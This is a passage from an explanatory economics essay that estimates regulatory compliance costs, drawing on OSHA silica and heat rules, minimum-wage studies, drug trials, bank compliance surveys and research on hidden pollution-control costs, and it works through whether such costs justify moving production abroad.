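| Industry | Cost as share of revenue | Cost as share of profit | Implied profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron foundries | 0.22% | 4.96% | 4.4% |
| Steel foundries | 0.25% | 5.62% | 4.4% |
| Oil and gas support, including fracking | 0.56% | 7.94% | 7.1% |
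| Foundation, structure and exterior contractors | 0.12% | 3.66% | 3.3% |

These are industry averages. An employer that already met the new limit would pay little, so some others must pay more than the average.

### What OSHA means by affordable

Courts consider an OSHA standard economically feasible unless its costs "threaten massive dislocation to, or imperil the existence of" an industry. A feasible standard may still drive some companies out of business. OSHA presumes that a standard is feasible if it costs an industry less than 1 percent of revenue and less than 10 percent of profit, and looks more closely at any industry where costs exceed either threshold.

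The U.S. Department of Labor defends the 1 percent threshold with studies of earlier OSHA standards, in which costs below that level were unlikely to eliminate an industry or change its competitive structure much. It calls 10 percent of profit modest because profit rates can vary by more than 40 percent from year to year.

The profit test is the stricter of the two whenever an industry's profit margin is below 10 percent. For a contractor with a 3.3 percent margin, a rule that costs 0.33 percent of revenue takes 10 percent of profit. In general industry and shipyards, OSHA found no industry in which the silica rule cost more than 1 percent of revenue, but eight in which it cost more than 10 percent of profit, with a maximum of 31 percent. OSHA then examined how much profits fluctuated in those eight industries and how exposed they were to foreign trade, and concluded that all eight could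 survive.

OSHA estimated that the cost would be a larger share of profit for small firms, including 12 percent for very small steel foundries and 29 percent for very small fracking firms. It uses a lower threshold, 5 percent of profit, to decide whether a rule significantly affects small businesses. Fifteen industries exceeded that threshold, according to American Action Forum's *Regulation Review*. OSHA still found the rule feasible because the law protects industries rather than individual firms.

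These tests provide only partial evidence about relocation. An industry can survive nationally while its most exposed plants close or move, so researchers have also tracked firms after safety inspections. An owner may be able to bear a cost of 31 percent of profit at an existing plant but still be discouraged from building another.

The estimates can also be wrong by far more than the margin by which an industry passes. OSHA estimated that the proposed silica rule would cost general industry $132.5m a year. In an analysis submitted by industry groups, consultants estimated $4.7bn, about 35 times as much, even without the cost of meeting the old limit. If the same ratio applied to iron foundries, their compliance cost would rise from 0.22 percent of revenue to nearly 8 percent, more than their entire profit.

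The disagreement was mostly about existing equipment. The consultants assumed that an employer would install a full set of new controls if even one worker in a job category breathed more dust than the limit allowed. OSHA assumed that the employer would often need only to repair a fan, improve the cleaning or change how people worked. OSHA's assumption seems more realistic for plants close to the limit, while the consultants' seems more realistic for plants with no controls. The true cost depends on how many plants of each kind there are.

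A more recent proposal would require employers to protect workers from heat with a prevention plan, training, drinking water and, when the temperature reaches 90 degrees Fahrenheit, a 15-minute break every two hours. OSHA estimates that this would cost $7.8bn a year, or $3,085 per workplace on average, according to Trucking Dive. The estimate for a grain or oilseed farm is $1,172, or 0.11 percent of revenue, according to Agri-Pulse's *Heat proposal should be affordable for farms, OSHA says*.

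NFIB, a lobby group for independent businesses, warns in *OSHAs proposed Heat Standard* (2026) that some small businesses may have to hire extra staff or may choose to close in the warmer months. An average cost of 0.11 percent of revenue doesn't rule that out, because a farm that employs many people outdoors in Texas would pay far more than one in North Dakota whose owner drives the combine. But some employers would pay less than the rule's requirements suggest, because precautions they already take belong in the baseline. A farm employers' representative told Agri-Pulse that farmers already include heat precautions in their safety plans.

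### Labor standards and the wage share

The cost of a labor standard is easier to estimate, because it usually changes the price of labor directly. For a minimum wage, the formula is:

cost as share of revenue = wages as share of revenue × share of wages affected × percentage raise

The share of wages affected usually matters most. Suppose a new minimum wage raises a tenth of the invented plant's wage bill by 15 percent. The cost is 16 percent × 10 percent × 15 percent, or 0.24 percent of shipments. If the rule raised every worker's wages by 15 percent, the cost would be 2.4 percent of shipments.

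Fast food is closer to the second case. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and the economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed restaurants there and in neighboring eastern Pennsylvania before and after the change. About half of the workers at the average New Jersey restaurant had earned less than the new minimum. They assumed that those workers got a raise of about 15 percent and that labor was 30 percent of a restaurant's costs, so the expected increase in costs was 30 percent × 50 percent × 15 percent, or 2.25 percent.

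Some of that raise might have happened without the law, so the Pennsylvania restaurants provide a comparison. Average starting pay there stayed at about $4.60, while in New Jersey it rose from $4.61 to $5.08, so almost all of New Jersey's increase seems to be due to the law. The formula still gives an upper estimate of the net cost, because better pay can reduce quitting and restaurants can cut hours or other benefits.

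A cost of 2.25 percent is more than three times the average manufacturer's cost of running pollution controls in 1991, but it gave the restaurants little reason to leave, because their customers were in New Jersey and every nearby competitor had to pay the same minimum wage. A clothing factory with the same increase in costs could lose its orders to a supplier in another country.

The same formula works for limits on working hours. If 4 percent of the plant's wage bill pays for hours beyond the limit, and the law requires an extra 50 percent for those hours, the cost is 16 percent × 4 percent × 50 percent, or 0.32 percent of shipments. The plant can reduce this cost by hiring more people or rearranging shifts.

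The cost of paid breaks can be estimated the same way, using the share of working time lost instead of the raise. OSHA's heat proposal would require fifteen minutes of break in every two hours on hot days, which is 12.5 percent of working time. If a tenth of the year's working days are that hot, the breaks would take 1.25 percent of yearly paid time. For a business whose wages are 30 percent of revenue, that is about 0.4 percent of revenue, more than three times OSHA's figure for grain farms, which need few workers for each dollar of sales. The calculation overstates the cost because it assumes that nobody rests in the heat today and that rested workers get no more done afterward.

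### Where compliance takes a large share

In some industries the cost is much larger than a few percent. Drug development is the clearest case, because since 1962 US law has required a company to show in controlled studies that a new drug works before selling it. Using confidential data from ten companies on 106 drugs, Joseph DiMasi and two other economists estimated that companies spent an average of $1.4bn on research per approved drug, in 2013 dollars and including money spent on drugs that failed. Trials in humans accounted for $965m, or 69 percent.

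That 69 percent is a share of research spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that drug companies spent about a quarter of their net revenue on research and development in 2019. If 69 percent of that went to human trials, the trials cost about 17 percent of revenue, more than 25 times what the average manufacturer spent on running pollution controls in 1991. Delay adds to the cost. DiMasi and his co-authors' total rises from $1.4bn to $2.6bn when they include the return investors could have earned elsewhere while waiting for the drug to reach the market.

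The 17 percent is an upper limit on the cost of the rule, because companies would run some trials without it. They need to know whether a drug works before they spend money on manufacturing and selling it, and doctors and insurers want evidence too. No reliable estimate exists of how much testing companies would do without the rule. If they would do half of the current testing anyway, the rule would cost about 9 percent of revenue. Companies could not avoid this cost by moving abroad, because the rule applies to any drug sold in the United States, wherever it is made.

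The cost of safety rules is harder to measure in nuclear construction because the rules affect almost every part of a plant. It should be measured as a share of construction cost, and is usually estimated by comparing plants built under earlier and later rules, but other things also changed between those plants. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a breakdown of American reactor costs. They found that "soft" factors, such as the supervision of labor, caused more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of the increase.

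An estimate that attributes the whole rise to regulation is therefore too high, though some of the extra supervision was a response to safety rules. Even if regulation accounts for only a modest share, its cost would be large by manufacturing standards. If construction, including finance, makes up 60 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, and safety rules account for a quarter of construction costs, the rules would account for 15 percent of the total cost of production.

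Reactor owners would pay for part of this even without rules. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ruined a reactor that had been in commercial service for about three months, and the cleanup cost about $1bn. Losses that large give owners a strong reason to spend on safety. But an owner does not bear all of the harm that an accident does to other people, so it would probably spend less than regulators require.

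Small banks are the best documented of these cases, although the figures are bankers' own estimates. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems 2025) used annual surveys from 2015 to 2024 that asked bankers how much of their spending was due to compliance. Among the smallest quarter of the banks surveyed, which had assets below $188m in 2024, compliance made up an average of 11.0 to 15.5 percent of personnel expenses, depending on the year. Among the largest quarter, it made up 5.6 to 9.6 percent.

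Salaries and benefits make up 54 percent of community banks' overhead, according to the Kansas City Fed. At that ratio, the smallest banks' compliance staff cost 6 to 8 percent of overhead. Compliance makes up a larger share of other categories. In the 2025 survey by CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, bankers attributed more than a third of their accounting and auditing costs to compliance (CSBS 2025). Compliance costs also look larger relative to profit. In the 2015 survey, compliance accounted for 11 percent of personnel expenses, but compliance costs equaled 22 percent of net income, according to Dodd Frank Update's *Compliance costs make up 22 percent of community bank net income* (2015).

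These results seem to contradict RegIndex, in which the smallest firms have the lowest shares. The difference probably comes from which firms count as small. Many of the smallest firms in RegIndex have only one or two employees and are exempt from many rules, while even a tiny bank needs someone to make sure it meets capital, lending and money-laundering rules.

The level is also much higher than in RegIndex, where the strict version gives 2.4 percent of wages for lenders. If the ratio of loose to strict estimates is the same for lenders as for the average firm, looser scoring would raise that to perhaps 6 percent, which is at the low end of what the largest community banks report. Some of the remaining gap may be exaggeration. Only about a tenth of banks answered the survey, and those that resent regulation may have been more willing to take part.

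The surveys also leave each banker to judge what the bank would spend without regulation. A bank would check its borrowers and audit its accounts even without a regulator, to limit losses from bad loans and fraud. One banker may count a whole audit as a compliance cost, while another counts only the parts the regulator asked for.

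## Correcting for costs that surveys miss

A banker who counts a whole audit as a compliance cost overstates the cost of regulation. A factory manager who fills in the PACE form may understate it, because the form covers spending on pollution control and a rule can cost a plant money in other ways. A rule can also save money that respondents don't think to subtract.

Jaffe and colleagues sort the costs of environmental rules into layers. PACE measures one layer, firms' capital and operating spending. Another layer covers other direct costs, such as legal work, managers' attention and interrupted production. A further layer is what they call negative costs, meaning savings from cleaner water, healthier workers or innovation. The least direct layers are effects on the wider economy, such as discouraged investment and unemployment. The table uses these layers to show how a plant's reported cost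 can differ from what the rule really costs the plant's owner.

| Source of error | Reported cost is |
|---|---|
| The plant would have controlled some pollution anyway | Too high |
| New equipment cuts pollution and also improves the product | Too high or too low, depending on how the manager splits the bill |
| Managers spend time on the rule | Too low |
| Installing or running controls interrupts production | Too low |
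| Permits cause delay, or disputes go to court | Too low |
| Suppliers pass on their own compliance costs | Too low |
| The plant recovers materials or its workers are healthier | Too high |
| A plant closes because of the rule | Too low, since it counts as zero |
| A firm decides not to build a plant | Too low, since there is no plant to survey |

Some of these errors are large compared with the $0.62m a year that the hypothetical $100m plant spends on running its pollution controls. If fitting a filter stops production for a week and the plant cannot make up the lost sales, it loses a week's shipments and saves only a week's materials and energy, at a net cost of about $0.85m. Delay can cost more, since an owner who has put $50m into a new plant and waits a year for a permit forgoes $3.5m at 7 percent interest. Jaffe and colleagues note that American regulation involves a lot of litigation,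 while British regulators and firms have a reputation for cooperating, but there are essentially no data on what the difference costs.

Closures are harder to value. Suppose an old plant earns $1m a year and would have to spend $3m a year to comply with a new rule. Its owner closes it and loses the $1m a year, less whatever the site and capital can earn elsewhere. The survey records no compliance cost for the plant, which is too low, but $3m would be too high, because an owner closes a plant only when closing costs less than complying.

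The largest cost that surveys miss may be that of plants that firms never build because of regulation. *Effects of Air Quality Regulation* (Becker and Henderson, 1997) estimates that strict air-quality rules cut the expected number of new plants in polluting industries by 40 to 50 percent in the counties where they applied.

Effects on the wider economy matter more to a government than to a firm choosing a site. Jaffe and colleagues review a simulation by the economists Dale Jorgenson and Peter Wilcoxen, in which environmental rules had made American output about 1.7 percent lower by 1985 than it would have been without them. That loss was roughly as large as the direct costs and came on top of them. The investment the rules required contributed more to the loss than any other cost in the simulation. A single firm could escape little of the loss by moving.

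### What one reported dollar really costs

Since the errors run in both directions, they might cancel out. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (1999), in *The Cost of Environmental Protection*, tested this by estimating how much a plant's total costs rise when it reports one more dollar of environmental spending. According to an early draft, *Are We Overstating the Economic Costs of Environmental Protection?* (1997), the data cover more than 800 plants in eleven industries from 1979 to 1991.

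They used a cost function, an equation that predicts what it costs a plant to make a given output at given prices for labor, energy, materials and capital. If pollution control has no side effects, a plant that spends more on it should have the same other costs as before. Higher other costs would indicate a hidden burden, and lower ones a hidden saving. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(other costs) = terms for output, input prices, year and plant + α × (reported environmental spending ÷ other costs)

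In most of these plants, environmental spending is only about 1 to 3 percent of other costs. At that size, α nearly equals the dollar change in other costs for each extra dollar of reported spending, so the true cost of a reported dollar is about 1 + α dollars. An α of zero means the reports are accurate, while an α below −1 means the plant saves more from regulation than it spends on compliance.

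The table gives 1 + α for the four industries with the most environmental spending, with standard errors in brackets.

| Industry | Following each plant over time | Pooling all plants |
|---|---|---|
| Pulp and paper | $0.38 (0.27) | $0.92 (0.25) |
| Plastics | $1.38 (0.70) | $0.87 (0.57) |
| Petroleum | $1.59 (0.59) | $2.56 (0.55) |
| Steel | $0.93 (0.47) | $2.98 (0.39) |
| Average, weighted by precision | $0.73 (0.21) | $1.57 (0.19) |

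The two columns use data from the same plants but lead to opposite conclusions. The first comes from a fixed-effects model, which gives each plant its own baseline and uses only year-to-year changes in its costs. The second comes from a pooled model, which also uses cost differences between plants.

The 1997 draft explains the difference with two imaginary plants. At each plant, total costs rise by $0.50 when environmental spending rises by $1. But one plant spends on average $0.50 more on the environment than the other, and its total costs are $1 higher. Pooling the data mixes the slope within plants (0.5) with the slope between them (2), which gives 1.5 in the draft's example.

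The right slope depends on why the plants differ. If one plant is old and badly run, its pollution costs and all its other costs may be higher, but the rule did not cause the higher other costs. Morgenstern and colleagues prefer fixed effects for this reason. But year-to-year changes within a plant may be largely reporting errors, which can hide a real effect.

Errors in reported environmental spending can make the saving look too large. If other costs are calculated by subtracting reported environmental spending from total costs, a plant that over-reports by $1 appears to have saved $1 elsewhere. Morgenstern and colleagues reply that such errors would pull α toward zero, so the true saving would be even larger than they found, but this need not be true when other costs are calculated this way.

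The average of 73 cents is also less informative than it looks. It weights the four industries' estimates by precision, so pulp and paper, which has the smallest standard error, gets 59 percent of the weight but accounts for only 16 percent of the industries' environmental spending. Weighting by spending instead makes petroleum dominate and raises the average to about $1.24, with a standard error of about 34 cents. A later summary of the study, *The Cost of Environmental Protection* (2001), gives a spending-weighted average of 82 cents, with a standard error of 42 cents, while the 1997 draft put the figure at 13 cents, with a standard error of 61 cents. All these averages are statistically compatible with plants reporting their costs accurately on average, so they don't establish that plants overstate them.

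The study's estimates for single industries are much less reliable. The 95 percent confidence interval for petroleum runs from $0.43 to $2.75 per reported dollar. Some estimates for industries that spend little on pollution control are implausible, such as more than $20 for motor vehicles, and Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that their model does not fit those industries.

### Why one study of steel found ten dollars

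By contrast, Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), in *Estimating the hidden costs of environmental regulation*, found that a $1 increase in visible environmental costs at 55 steel mills went with a $10 to $11 increase in total costs, of which $9 to $10 was hidden in other accounts. They also interviewed corporate managers and plant accountants. If total costs rose by that much for every dollar steelmakers reported, the 1.5 percent of shipments that the primary metals industry spent on running pollution controls in 1991 would become at least 15 percent.

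Part of the gap comes from comparing mills with one another. When Morgenstern and colleagues pooled their steel plants, their estimate rose from $0.93 to $2.98, close to the $3.28 for steel in *Pollution Abatement Costs, Regulation, and Plant-Level Productivity*, by Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian. Gray and Shadbegian also found $1.74 for paper mills and $1.35 for oil refineries, and all their figures come only from differences between plants.

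Pooling still leaves a long way to go from $3 to $10. The rest probably comes from the form of the equation. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a 1997 paper on steel by Joshi, Lave and two others, which assumed that a 1 percent rise in environmental costs always raises total costs by the same percentage. The estimate was 0.3 percent. To turn that into dollars, one multiplies it by the ratio of total costs to environmental costs:

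true cost of one more reported dollar = 0.3 × (total costs ÷ environmental costs)

This gives 0.3 ÷ 0.03, or $10, for a mill where environmental costs are 3 percent of the total, and $30 for one where they are 1 percent. The less a mill spends on the environment, the more each dollar appears to cost it, which is hard to believe. The 1997 paper's range was $7 to $12, so the published $10 to $11 probably depends on a similar assumption.

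Multiplying reported compliance costs by one to three is easier to defend than multiplying them by ten. Surveys do miss some costs, because accountants put some environmental costs in other accounts and the plants that tested the PACE form often left out figures they were unsure of. But in the fixed-effects estimate for steel, the 95 percent confidence interval has an upper bound of about $1.85 in total costs for each dollar of reported costs.

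Researchers have had to retract large multipliers before. Gray and Shadbegian first found that output fell by $3 to $4 for each dollar of abatement spending. Jaffe and colleagues explain that data errors produced much of this result. Gray and Shadbegian had used value added both to measure productivity and as the denominator of the abatement share. A plant that mistakenly underreported its value added would therefore seem to have low productivity and a high abatement share, even if the two were unrelated.

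### Comparing counties instead of asking plants

All these studies start from what plants report. Another approach ignores the reports and compares plants under strict rules with similar plants under looser ones. American air-quality law makes this possible. Each year the federal government designates every county as in attainment or nonattainment of the standard for each major pollutant. In a nonattainment county, a large new source of that pollutant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate regardless of cost, and its owner must secure an equal or greater cut in emissions elsewhere in the county, according to the Cato Institute's *Should PM2.5 Regulation Be Decentralized?*

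A county's status is useful to researchers because local industry does not choose it. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, note that the standard is federal and that pollution levels depend heavily on wind and rain. Two counties with similar factories can therefore face different rules.

Suppose, for example, that productivity at polluting plants grows by 1 percent in nonattainment counties and 5 percent in attainment counties, a gap of 4 points. Growth may be slower in nonattainment counties for reasons other than the rules, so the researcher also looks at plants that do not emit the pollutant. Their productivity grows by 4 percent in nonattainment counties and 5 percent in attainment counties, a gap of 1 point. The researcher subtracts this gap from the first and attributes the remaining 3 points to the rules.

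Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, applied the nonattainment comparison to nearly 1.2 million plant observations from the Annual Survey of Manufactures for 1972 to 1993. They found that stricter air-quality rules lowered total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined, by about 2.6 percent among polluting plants that survived. Ozone rules had the largest effect, and rules on particulates and sulfur dioxide also reduced productivity.

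Greenstone and colleagues then corrected for two things that make the productivity loss look too small. Researchers usually observe a plant's sales revenue, not the number of units it makes, so a regulated plant that produces less and charges more can seem as productive as before. The plants that regulation hurts most may also close, which leaves stronger plants in the data. With both corrections, the estimated loss rises to 4.8 percent. They put the annual cost at roughly $21bn, or about 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits in the period.

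The comparison leaves out any cost that plants in clean and dirty counties bear equally, so it understates the total burden of air regulation. It may also overstate the national loss. If orders move from regulated plants to plants in cleaner counties, the plants that gain orders may become more productive as they grow, which would widen the measured gap.

Becker and Henderson, in *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, used the same design and also found higher production costs in nonattainment counties, especially at younger plants. The Cato Institute reports that they estimated the increase at 4 to 18 percent of average total costs, depending on the industry. Their estimates from PACE answers were generally lower, which suggests that the survey misses part of the burden at these plants.

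### How the loss fits with a survey share below 1 percent

A productivity loss of 4.8 percent can be consistent with a survey in which pollution control costs 0.62 percent of shipments, because the survey figure is an average over all manufacturing, while the 4.8 percent applies only to polluting plants in regulated counties.

To compare the $21bn loss fairly with the survey figure, it has to be spread over all manufacturers. It equaled 8.8 percent of their profits. If profits were 8 percent of shipments, as at the invented plant, the loss was 0.70 percent of shipments (8.8 percent × 8 percent). At a 5 percent profit margin, it would be 0.44 percent. Both estimates are below 1 percent, like the survey figure.

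The survey could still have missed some costs. It covers air, water and solid waste in every county, while the $21bn covers only the extra burden of air rules in nonattainment counties. Plants' reported spending on that extra burden must therefore have been much less than 0.62 percent of all shipments.

If a plant that bears the burden gets 4.8 percent less output from the same inputs, each unit costs 5.0 percent more to make (1 ÷ 0.952 = 1.050). For the invented plant, with production costs of $92m, that is $4.6m a year, more than half its profit. The uncorrected figure of 2.6 percent gives about $2.5m. Both sums already include most of the plant's spending on pollution control, because the staff and equipment involved count among its inputs, so adding the $0.62m would count most of it twice.

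Petroleum, the broad industry with the highest costs in the 1991 survey, reported costs of about 2.7 percent of shipments, including capital spending. The uncorrected estimate is about the same size, and the corrected one is 1.8 times as large. So heavily regulated plants could plausibly have hidden costs somewhat smaller than their reported costs, but not ten times as large. Using the invented plant's figures, the 0.70 percent for the whole sector and the 4.6 percent for affected plants are consistent if the affected plants made about 15 percent of manufacturers' shipments.

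### The cost of opening a plant

Productivity studies compare working plants, so they reveal little about the cost of opening one. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected American makers of Portland cement. He argues that the usual analysis of such a law, an engineer's estimate of compliance costs, ignores effects on entry, investment and market power, which matter in an industry where fixed costs limit the number of producers. He modeled competition between a few large producers over time and used the model to estimate their costs, including the cost of entering the market.

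Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that the amendments did not change the cost of producing another tonne of cement, but raised the cost of building a plant on a new site by $5m to $10m because they required certification and testing. Spread over twenty years at 7 percent, that is roughly $0.45m to $0.9m a year. For a newcomer the size of the invented plant, this annual entry cost alone would be about as large as the yearly cost of running pollution controls.

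Existing cement makers pay none of this, so their survey answers would suggest that the amendments cost almost nothing, even if the amendments kept rivals out and raised the price of cement.

Permits also affect how firms build. Becker and Henderson found that new plants in nonattainment counties started 50 to 100 percent larger than those elsewhere, though plants more than ten years old did not differ in size. Owners apparently preferred to build everything at once rather than negotiate again for each expansion. An owner whose plant is too big for its first few years is paying for idle equipment, and would probably not report that cost as pollution control.

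Many rules exempt older plants, which helps those plants survive but, as Jaffe and colleagues point out, discourages investment in newer, more efficient factories. An exempt plant reports a low compliance cost, but if its owner keeps it running only because a replacement would face stricter rules, that figure leaves out the cost of using outdated equipment.

### Forecasts that proved too high

Estimates made before a rule takes effect, by contrast, tend to be too high. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, collected a dozen cases in which researchers had compared a forecast of a rule's cost with the actual cost. Every forecast was too high, and all but one were at least double the actual cost. When OSHA regulated asbestos in the early 1970s, it hired a consulting firm to estimate the cost. Two later studies found that the firm's estimate was more than twice what employers paid, because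 it had assumed too little change in how they worked.

Jaffe and colleagues give a general reason for such errors. Forecasters have to assume that firms will use technology close to what already exists, but a rule gives firms and their suppliers a reason to invent cheaper ways to comply. Jaffe and colleagues cite evidence that patents for environmental technology rise one to two years after compliance costs do.

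A dozen cases are a small sample, and researchers may be more likely to revisit forecasts that look wrong. Actual costs can also be lower than forecast because some firms disobey the rule or close, which doesn't mean that complying is cheap. Still, the record is a reason to discount industry forecasts such as the $4.7bn for silica, and perhaps OSHA's own $132.5m.

A survey taken after a rule takes effect records what firms paid with the technology they ended up using. Its figures already reflect the savings from better pollution controls, so the evidence above doesn't show that surveys overstate costs.

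### Can a rule pay for itself?

Porter and van der Linde (1995) went further. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, they argue that strict, well-designed environmental standards can trigger innovation that offsets part of the cost of compliance, or even more than offsets it and leaves firms better off. They argue that pollution is often wasted material, so a firm that reduces it may also use its inputs better.

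Porter and van der Linde argue that profit-seeking firms can miss such improvements without a rule because their managers have limited attention and incomplete information. They cite an EPA program that advised volunteer firms on efficient lighting. Nearly 80 percent of the projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the firms had not undertaken them before joining.

Their other evidence comes from individual cases. Dow Chemical had to close some evaporation ponds, so it spent $250,000 changing its process, which saved it $2.4m a year. Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and found a substitute that lowered its costs and improved quality.

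Some of the cases are weaker when compared with what the firm would have done without the rule. A 3M plant that coated tablets spent $60,000 to switch from solvents to water, which avoided $180,000 of pollution-control equipment and saved $15,000 a year on solvents. Without regulation, 3M would not have needed the equipment, so the $60,000 would have saved only the $15,000 a year and taken four years to pay back. That is a modest investment, and 3M might reasonably have put the money elsewhere.

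Porter and van der Linde concede that nobody had tabulated such savings broadly and that innovation cannot always cover the full cost, especially at first. Successful cases cannot show how often firms fail to find savings. Morgenstern and colleagues make the same criticism of case studies. They add that a study often cited to support Porter found stronger economies in states with strict environmental laws but did not control for many other differences between the states.

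Reasonable evidence supports the claim that some rules partly pay for themselves. A plant may sell materials it recovers from its waste, or make other improvements while it is shut down for environmental work. In pulp and paper, Morgenstern and colleagues found that each reported dollar of environmental spending raised total costs by only 38 cents, and they could not rule out that plants saved more than they spent.

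The strong form, in which rules generally leave regulated firms better off, does not fit the evidence. It would require α below −1, and the four-industry average of −0.27 is more than three standard errors above that. This test could miss savings that take many years to appear, but Greenstone and colleagues followed American manufacturing for two decades and still found lower productivity at regulated plants.

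Their one result in Porter's favor is that carbon monoxide rules appear to have raised measured productivity, especially at refineries, possibly because refineries can burn the gas and use the heat. Ozone rules, which had the largest negative effect, mostly require plants to control solvents, fuel vapors and nitrogen oxides, which often cost more to recover than they are worth.

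## Working out whether a cost difference justifies moving

Pollution control costs the average American manufacturer roughly 1 percent of sales, perhaps somewhat more counting hidden costs, and heavily regulated plants several percent. Whether that is enough to make an owner move depends on how much moving costs.

### The relocation test

A move pays if the savings it brings, valued in today's money, exceed what the owner spends or loses on the move and cannot get back:

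yearly saving × annuity factor > unrecoverable cost of moving

annuity factor = (1 − 1 / (1 + r)^t) / r

The annuity factor converts a yearly sum into its value today. At a discount rate (r) of 8 percent over 20 years (t), it is 9.8, so saving $1 a year is worth $9.80 now. The formula for the scrubber would give a slightly higher factor, because it puts each payment at the start of the year instead of the end.

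The unrecoverable cost includes buildings and machines that the owner can neither ship nor sell at full value, severance pay, training a new workforce, and output lost while the new plant starts up. Suppose this comes to $60m for the invented plant, which ships $100m of goods a year. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) provides a partial check. In its data on 382 American industries, structures alone were worth an average of 24 percent of a year's shipments, or $24m for a plant of this size. The other costs would have to make up the remaining $36m, which is plausible but is an assumption. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

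| What the owner would save by moving | Yearly saving | Value over 20 years | Share of the $60m moving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution-control costs at the average plant's level, 0.6% of shipments | $0.6m | $5.9m | 10% |
| Pollution-control costs at a refinery's level, 1.8% of shipments | $1.8m | $17.7m | 29% |
| Half of a $16m wage bill | $8.0m | $78.5m | 131% |

To break even on moving, the owner would have to save $6.1m a year, or 6.1 percent of shipments. Halving the wage bill would save more than that, but avoiding what the average plant spent on running its pollution controls in 1991 would save only about a tenth of it.

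The table overstates the benefit of moving because it assumes that the new site has no pollution-control costs. If the owner saved only the gap between American and Mexican costs in the trade-group study, about $0.18m a year, the saving would be worth $1.8m. Shipping the goods back to American customers would more than cancel the 0.6 percent saving if it added costs equal to 1 percent of shipments. The wage saving in the table is also too high if workers at the new site produce less per hour.

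The result depends heavily on how long the owner expects the saving to last. Over five years the annuity factor is only 4.0, so the refinery-level saving would be worth $7.2m, and even halving the wage bill would be worth only $32m. An owner who expects the other country to tighten its rules soon therefore has little reason to move. Risk also matters, because an owner who worries about exchange rates or political unrest might use a discount rate of 15 percent. That lowers the 20-year factor to 6.3 and the value of the wage saving to $50m, which is less than the cost of moving.

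A low moving cost changes the answer just as much. If the owner could recover everything except the $24m of structures, a saving of 2.4 percent of shipments would justify the move. If moving cost only $5m, the average plant's 0.6 percent would be enough.

### Choosing a site for a new plant

An owner building a new plant has nothing to abandon, so choosing one site over another involves almost no unrecoverable cost. If the sites are otherwise equal, even a small yearly saving can determine the choice. Jaffe and colleagues make the same distinction between existing and new plants.

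Sites in different countries usually differ in more than compliance costs, so a firm choosing between them also considers the market the plant will serve, the skills of the workforce, the infrastructure and the stability of the government. One study that Jaffe and colleagues review found that multinational firms chose countries mainly for labor costs, access to markets and an existing industrial base, and that corporate tax rates had little or no effect.

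American states resemble one another more closely, so smaller cost differences can matter. The economist Timothy Bartik estimated that raising a state's corporate tax rate by a tenth, for example from 5 to 5.5 percent, reduces the number of new plants there by 2 to 3 percent. For the invented plant, that increase would be about $40,000 a year, or 0.04 percent of shipments, so a cost far below 1 percent can affect where firms build. For environmental rules, one of Bartik's studies found no statistically significant effect on where large companies put branch plants, while another found that stricter rules reduced small-business start-ups by a small but statistically significant amount.

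Such choices would take a long time to move an industry. If plants last 25 years, owners replace about 4 percent of an industry's capacity each year. Even if every replacement were built in the cheaper country, half of the industry would still be in the original country twelve years later. A study that covers only a few years, or counts only closures, could miss most of the shift.

### Losing sales without moving

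A firm that stays can still lose sales to foreign rivals with lower costs, which shifts production abroad without moving a factory. When stricter environmental rules in one place shift trade or production to places with laxer rules, economists call this the pollution haven effect, whether plants relocate or firms lose sales.

The size of the loss depends on how much of the cost the firm adds to its prices and how readily its customers switch:

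percentage of sales lost ≈ cost difference × pass-through × price elasticity

The cost difference is a percentage of the product's price. Pass-through is the part of the cost that the firm recovers by charging more. The price elasticity is the percentage by which the firm's sales fall when it alone raises its price by 1 percent. A maker of specialized pumps might face an elasticity of 3, because its customers cannot easily find a substitute, and a mill that sells a standard grade of steel might face one of 20. Both numbers are illustrative. The table shows what each firm loses if its costs rise by 1 percent of shipments and its rivals' costs do not.

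| What the firm does with the cost | Pump maker (elasticity 3) | Steel mill (elasticity 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on all of it | 3% of sales | 20% of sales |
| Passes on 70 percent | 2.1% of sales | 14% of sales |
| Absorbs all of it | No sales | No sales |

The 70 percent figure comes from *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing* (Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker, 2020), which studied plants that made boxes, bread, cement, concrete, gasoline and plywood between 1972 and 1997. When energy prices raised the cost of making one more unit by $1, the product's price rose by about $0.70 on average. Changes in energy prices tend to affect every plant in a region or industry at once, so these plants' competitors were often raising their prices too. A firm whose costs rise when its competitors' costs don't would probably pass on less of the increase.

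How much less depends on the elasticity. Suppose both firms have the invented plant's accounts, with $72m of spending on materials, energy and wages. If they can cut all of this in line with output, each 1 percent of sales lost reduces profit by about $0.28m. If both pass on 70 percent of the cost, the pump maker loses $0.6m of profit on lost sales and absorbs $0.3m, a total of $0.9m. The steel mill loses $3.9m on lost sales and absorbs $0.3m, a total of $4.2m. Absorbing the whole cost would take only $1m from either firm, so the mill should not raise its price. The loss of 14 to 20 percent of sales is therefore a poor forecast, because it would happen only if the mill did raise its price.

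In a highly competitive industry, a small cost difference may reduce profit before it reduces sales. If a plant with $100m in shipments and an 8 percent profit margin absorbs a cost of 1 percent of shipments, its profit falls from $8m to $7m, or by an eighth. The owner still has good reason to keep the plant open. But when the equipment wears out, the owner has to decide where to invest again, and may choose another location because the return is an eighth lower. Dechezleprêtre and Sato similarly note that differences in regulation can affect where firms put new plants and foreign investment if they expect those differences to last.

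### Five reasons for weak effects

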